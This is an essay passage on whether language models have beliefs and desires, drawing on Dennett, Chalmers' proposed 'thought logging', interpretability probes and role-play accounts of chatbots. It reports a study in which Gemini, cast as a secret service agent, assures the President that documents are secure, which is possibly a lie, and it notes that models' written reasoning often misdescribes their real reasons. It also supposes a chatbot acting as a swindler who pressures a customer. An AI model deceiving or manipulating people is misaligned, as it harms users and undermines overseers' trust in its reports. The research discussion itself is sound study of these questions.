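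The strength of this evidence depends on how well the stance would work on something that was not an agent. Language models learn from text by people who have beliefs and desires, so their output might be predictable in those terms even if they had none. Suppose you think a model has a 20 per cent chance of being an agent, and that its conversation would fit the stance with probability 0.95 if it is one and 0.8 if it only imitates agents. Finding that the conversation fits should raise your estimate to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.64), or about 23 per cent. Dennett could answer that anything so predictable is an agent, but List can't, because he treats the stance's success only as evidence of agency.

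Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, urge more caution. They use "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike language, much as people see faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with empathy from superficial cues, and Freire and colleagues point out that better conversation might only strengthen this illusion. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but a weaker objection to Dennett, whose test is whether predictions come true. A user who expected ELIZA to act on its apparent sympathy would have been wrong, whereas the agent in Smallville did organise its party.

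### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection, because the settings that reduce a network's errors are the ones that survive. Unlike mutations, the adjustments in training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter to teleosemantics, which is a reasonable view. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a theory that based content solely on evolution would be hard to apply to language models. Millikan's theory avoids this problem because it allows functions that come from learning.

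It is harder to decide what functions training gives a network. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word of existing texts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this stage favours probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Suppose that 60 per cent of the relevant texts wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia and the rest named Canberra. On the measure used for Centaur, a network that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 would have an average error of 0.67. One that gave "Canberra" 0.9 would have an average error of 1.42, so training would push it towards "Sydney".

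In the second stage, fine-tuning, people or other models rate the network's answers, and training favours the kinds of answer they rate highly. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuning tends to eliminate false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. *Language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports a similar suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think fine-tuning could give a model functions that concern the world and not just words. They add that a model might learn the rules of a game from pre-training alone if it saw enough records of play.

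However, raters can only reward what they believe is true, so one could also say that fine-tuning selects for approval. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, they would reward "Sydney". This is the same problem as the frog and the fly, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which extends teleosemantics to AI systems, acknowledges that critics find such indeterminacy unattractive. Nobody has a full record of how frogs evolved, but a company could record every example and adjustment in a network's training. If truth and approval had always coincided in training, even that record would not show which of them training selected for. This supports Dennett's claim that some questions about function have no answer.

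The network's states could still be about more than words or ratings. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that tracking the world may be an efficient way to predict text, as understanding physics would be for predicting a physics textbook. Some internal states could then have the function of tracking the world because this helps the network predict text, just as the heart has the function of pumping blood because this helps an animal survive.

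### Reading beliefs from a network

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then used probes to work out from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or nothing, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered the activity so that it represented a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network played just as well after one that its training games had left out.

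Goldstein and Levinstein take results like these as strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are less sure that the models have desires, because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

The Othello network's activity represents the current position, whereas most human beliefs persist even when the person isn't thinking about them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) expects to find such lasting beliefs in a network's weights. In one study he discusses, Meng and colleagues (2022) found a middle layer that was crucial when a language model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. By changing that layer, they made the model answer "Rome" instead, and it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

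This partly meets the challenge Ramsey and colleagues set their critics, to find something in a network that stands for a whole claim. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If the researchers had replaced one sentence of Mentalese with another, the model should have been able to use the new one whether the prompt began with the tower or with Rome. Feng and colleagues (2024) give Fodor more support. They trained some probes to find names and countries, and another to find which name went with which country. Together the probes could identify that, in a given story, Greg lives in Italy. The network thus seems to combine separate parts into a claim, as the language of thought requires.

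Chalmers proposes the long-term goal of "thought logging", a system that lists an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log needs to record whole propositions rather than just active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" occur both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". It also needs to record the AI's attitude to each proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting to start one.

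Current methods fall well short of this. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, re-describes a network's activity using a large set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers applied one with 34 million units to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified this unit's activity, the model constantly mentioned the bridge. But such units mostly correspond to concepts, not claims. Probes can detect claims, but researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each claim, and to do so they must know when the claim is true. Neither method clearly reveals goals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may include goals, but it often misdescribes why the model gave its answer.

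Dennett would not expect a detector that reads a system's internal states to find everything. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can rely on this habit even if nothing in the program represents that kind of attack and the program chooses each move by a separate search. The detector would also find nothing useful in Block's lookup table.

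Eliminativists could say that belief and desire are the wrong categories for machines so unlike us. Chalmers replies that even if we replace them, we will need something similar, such as goals and models of the world. He defines these loosely enough to include thermostats, so researchers do not have to decide whether AI systems have minds. Churchland could accept much of this, since Chalmers expects researchers to refine the old categories and perhaps replace them.

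### Which beliefs are the model's own

Smith and colleagues wanted clear examples of AI systems lying so they could test methods for detecting lies. To label a statement a lie, they had to know what the system believed, and they adopted Dennett's view that a system has whatever beliefs help us predict its behavior. They still found the labels very hard to assign.

In one test, researchers told a model that it was a secret service agent guarding classified documents and that nobody else knew about an incident that had occurred. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini assured him that they were and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. It may have been lying to the President, or it may have taken the instructions as a request for fiction. When the researchers told Gemini after such scenarios that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified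 itself as Gemini. This suggests that it was writing fiction, although the follow-up may itself have prompted Gemini to treat the scene as unreal.

In another test, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence that it was not or used prompts designed to make it break its instructions. It did not persist in this way when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed, in which case its answer was an honest mistake.

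Dennett's rule of thumb for attributing beliefs fits this result fairly well. A model can't look in a mirror to see which model it is, so a plain statement telling it may be the best evidence it has. Changing one's mind in response to such evidence doesn't show a lack of beliefs. It is unusual, though, that a single sentence can change so much and that the next conversation starts without it. Chalmers suggests that if a model's answer to a question depends on the wording, we treat the model like a person who only half believes something.

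Goals are also harder to attribute to language models than to animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume for a language model. It is also harder to check a model's words against its actions. If a man says the ice is safe but refuses to walk on it, we judge his beliefs by the refusal, but with a model that only converses, we have only its words to go on. Smith and colleagues therefore think it may be better to study models that can act, for example by writing and running software.

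### The network, the conversation and the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a part. We can then use words like "believes" and "wants" without ascribing to the model human characteristics it lacks. In their simpler account the chatbot plays one character, while in their more careful account it is a "superposition" of characters. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains that this superposition includes every character consistent with the dialogue so far.

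Suppose a chatbot's financial advice so far fits an honest adviser with probability 0.8 and a swindler with probability 0.2. It then says that the customer must decide tonight, which a swindler would say half the time and an honest adviser one time in ten. The probability of the swindler rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.08), or about 56 per cent. If you reran the conversation from just before that line, the chatbot might continue as the honest adviser. The network was the same throughout, but before that line there was no fact about whether the chatbot wanted the customer's money.

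*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) warns against treating the network as a person, but allows that treating a simulated character as one can help to predict it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says we talk to a virtual entity that is tied to the memory of a conversation and has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The forum post *tools agents and sycophantic things* similarly applies the intentional stance to a single chat. List attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer it runs on.

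Smallville gives a good reason not to attribute every desire to the network. GPT-3.5 ran all the agents, but only one had the goal of giving a party, so the desire belongs to the agent with that goal in its file. By contrast, almost any character the network produces can draw on the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. Dennett can attribute the desire to the agent and the knowledge to the network, since real patterns can overlap. But he then has to specify which system he is predicting before he can say what it believes, and one network may support millions of short-lived believers.

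The social view has more trouble with this. If a chatbot says that a train leaves at six, you can ask how it knows, and it may give a reason or take the claim back, as Brandom's speakers do. In another conversation, the same network may say that the train leaves at eight. Once the first conversation is over, nobody can hold the chatbot to what it said there, and a passenger who missed the train would complain to the company. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but need not have moral responsibility. The raters in fine-tuning correct the network, somewhat as people correct one another in McGeer's account, but the correction doesn't reach the conversation in which it made the mistake. An agent with a lasting memory would be a better candidate for social standing. If one of Smallville's residents promised to bring music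 to the party, the promise could still be in its file the next day, so the host could complain to the resident if it brought none.
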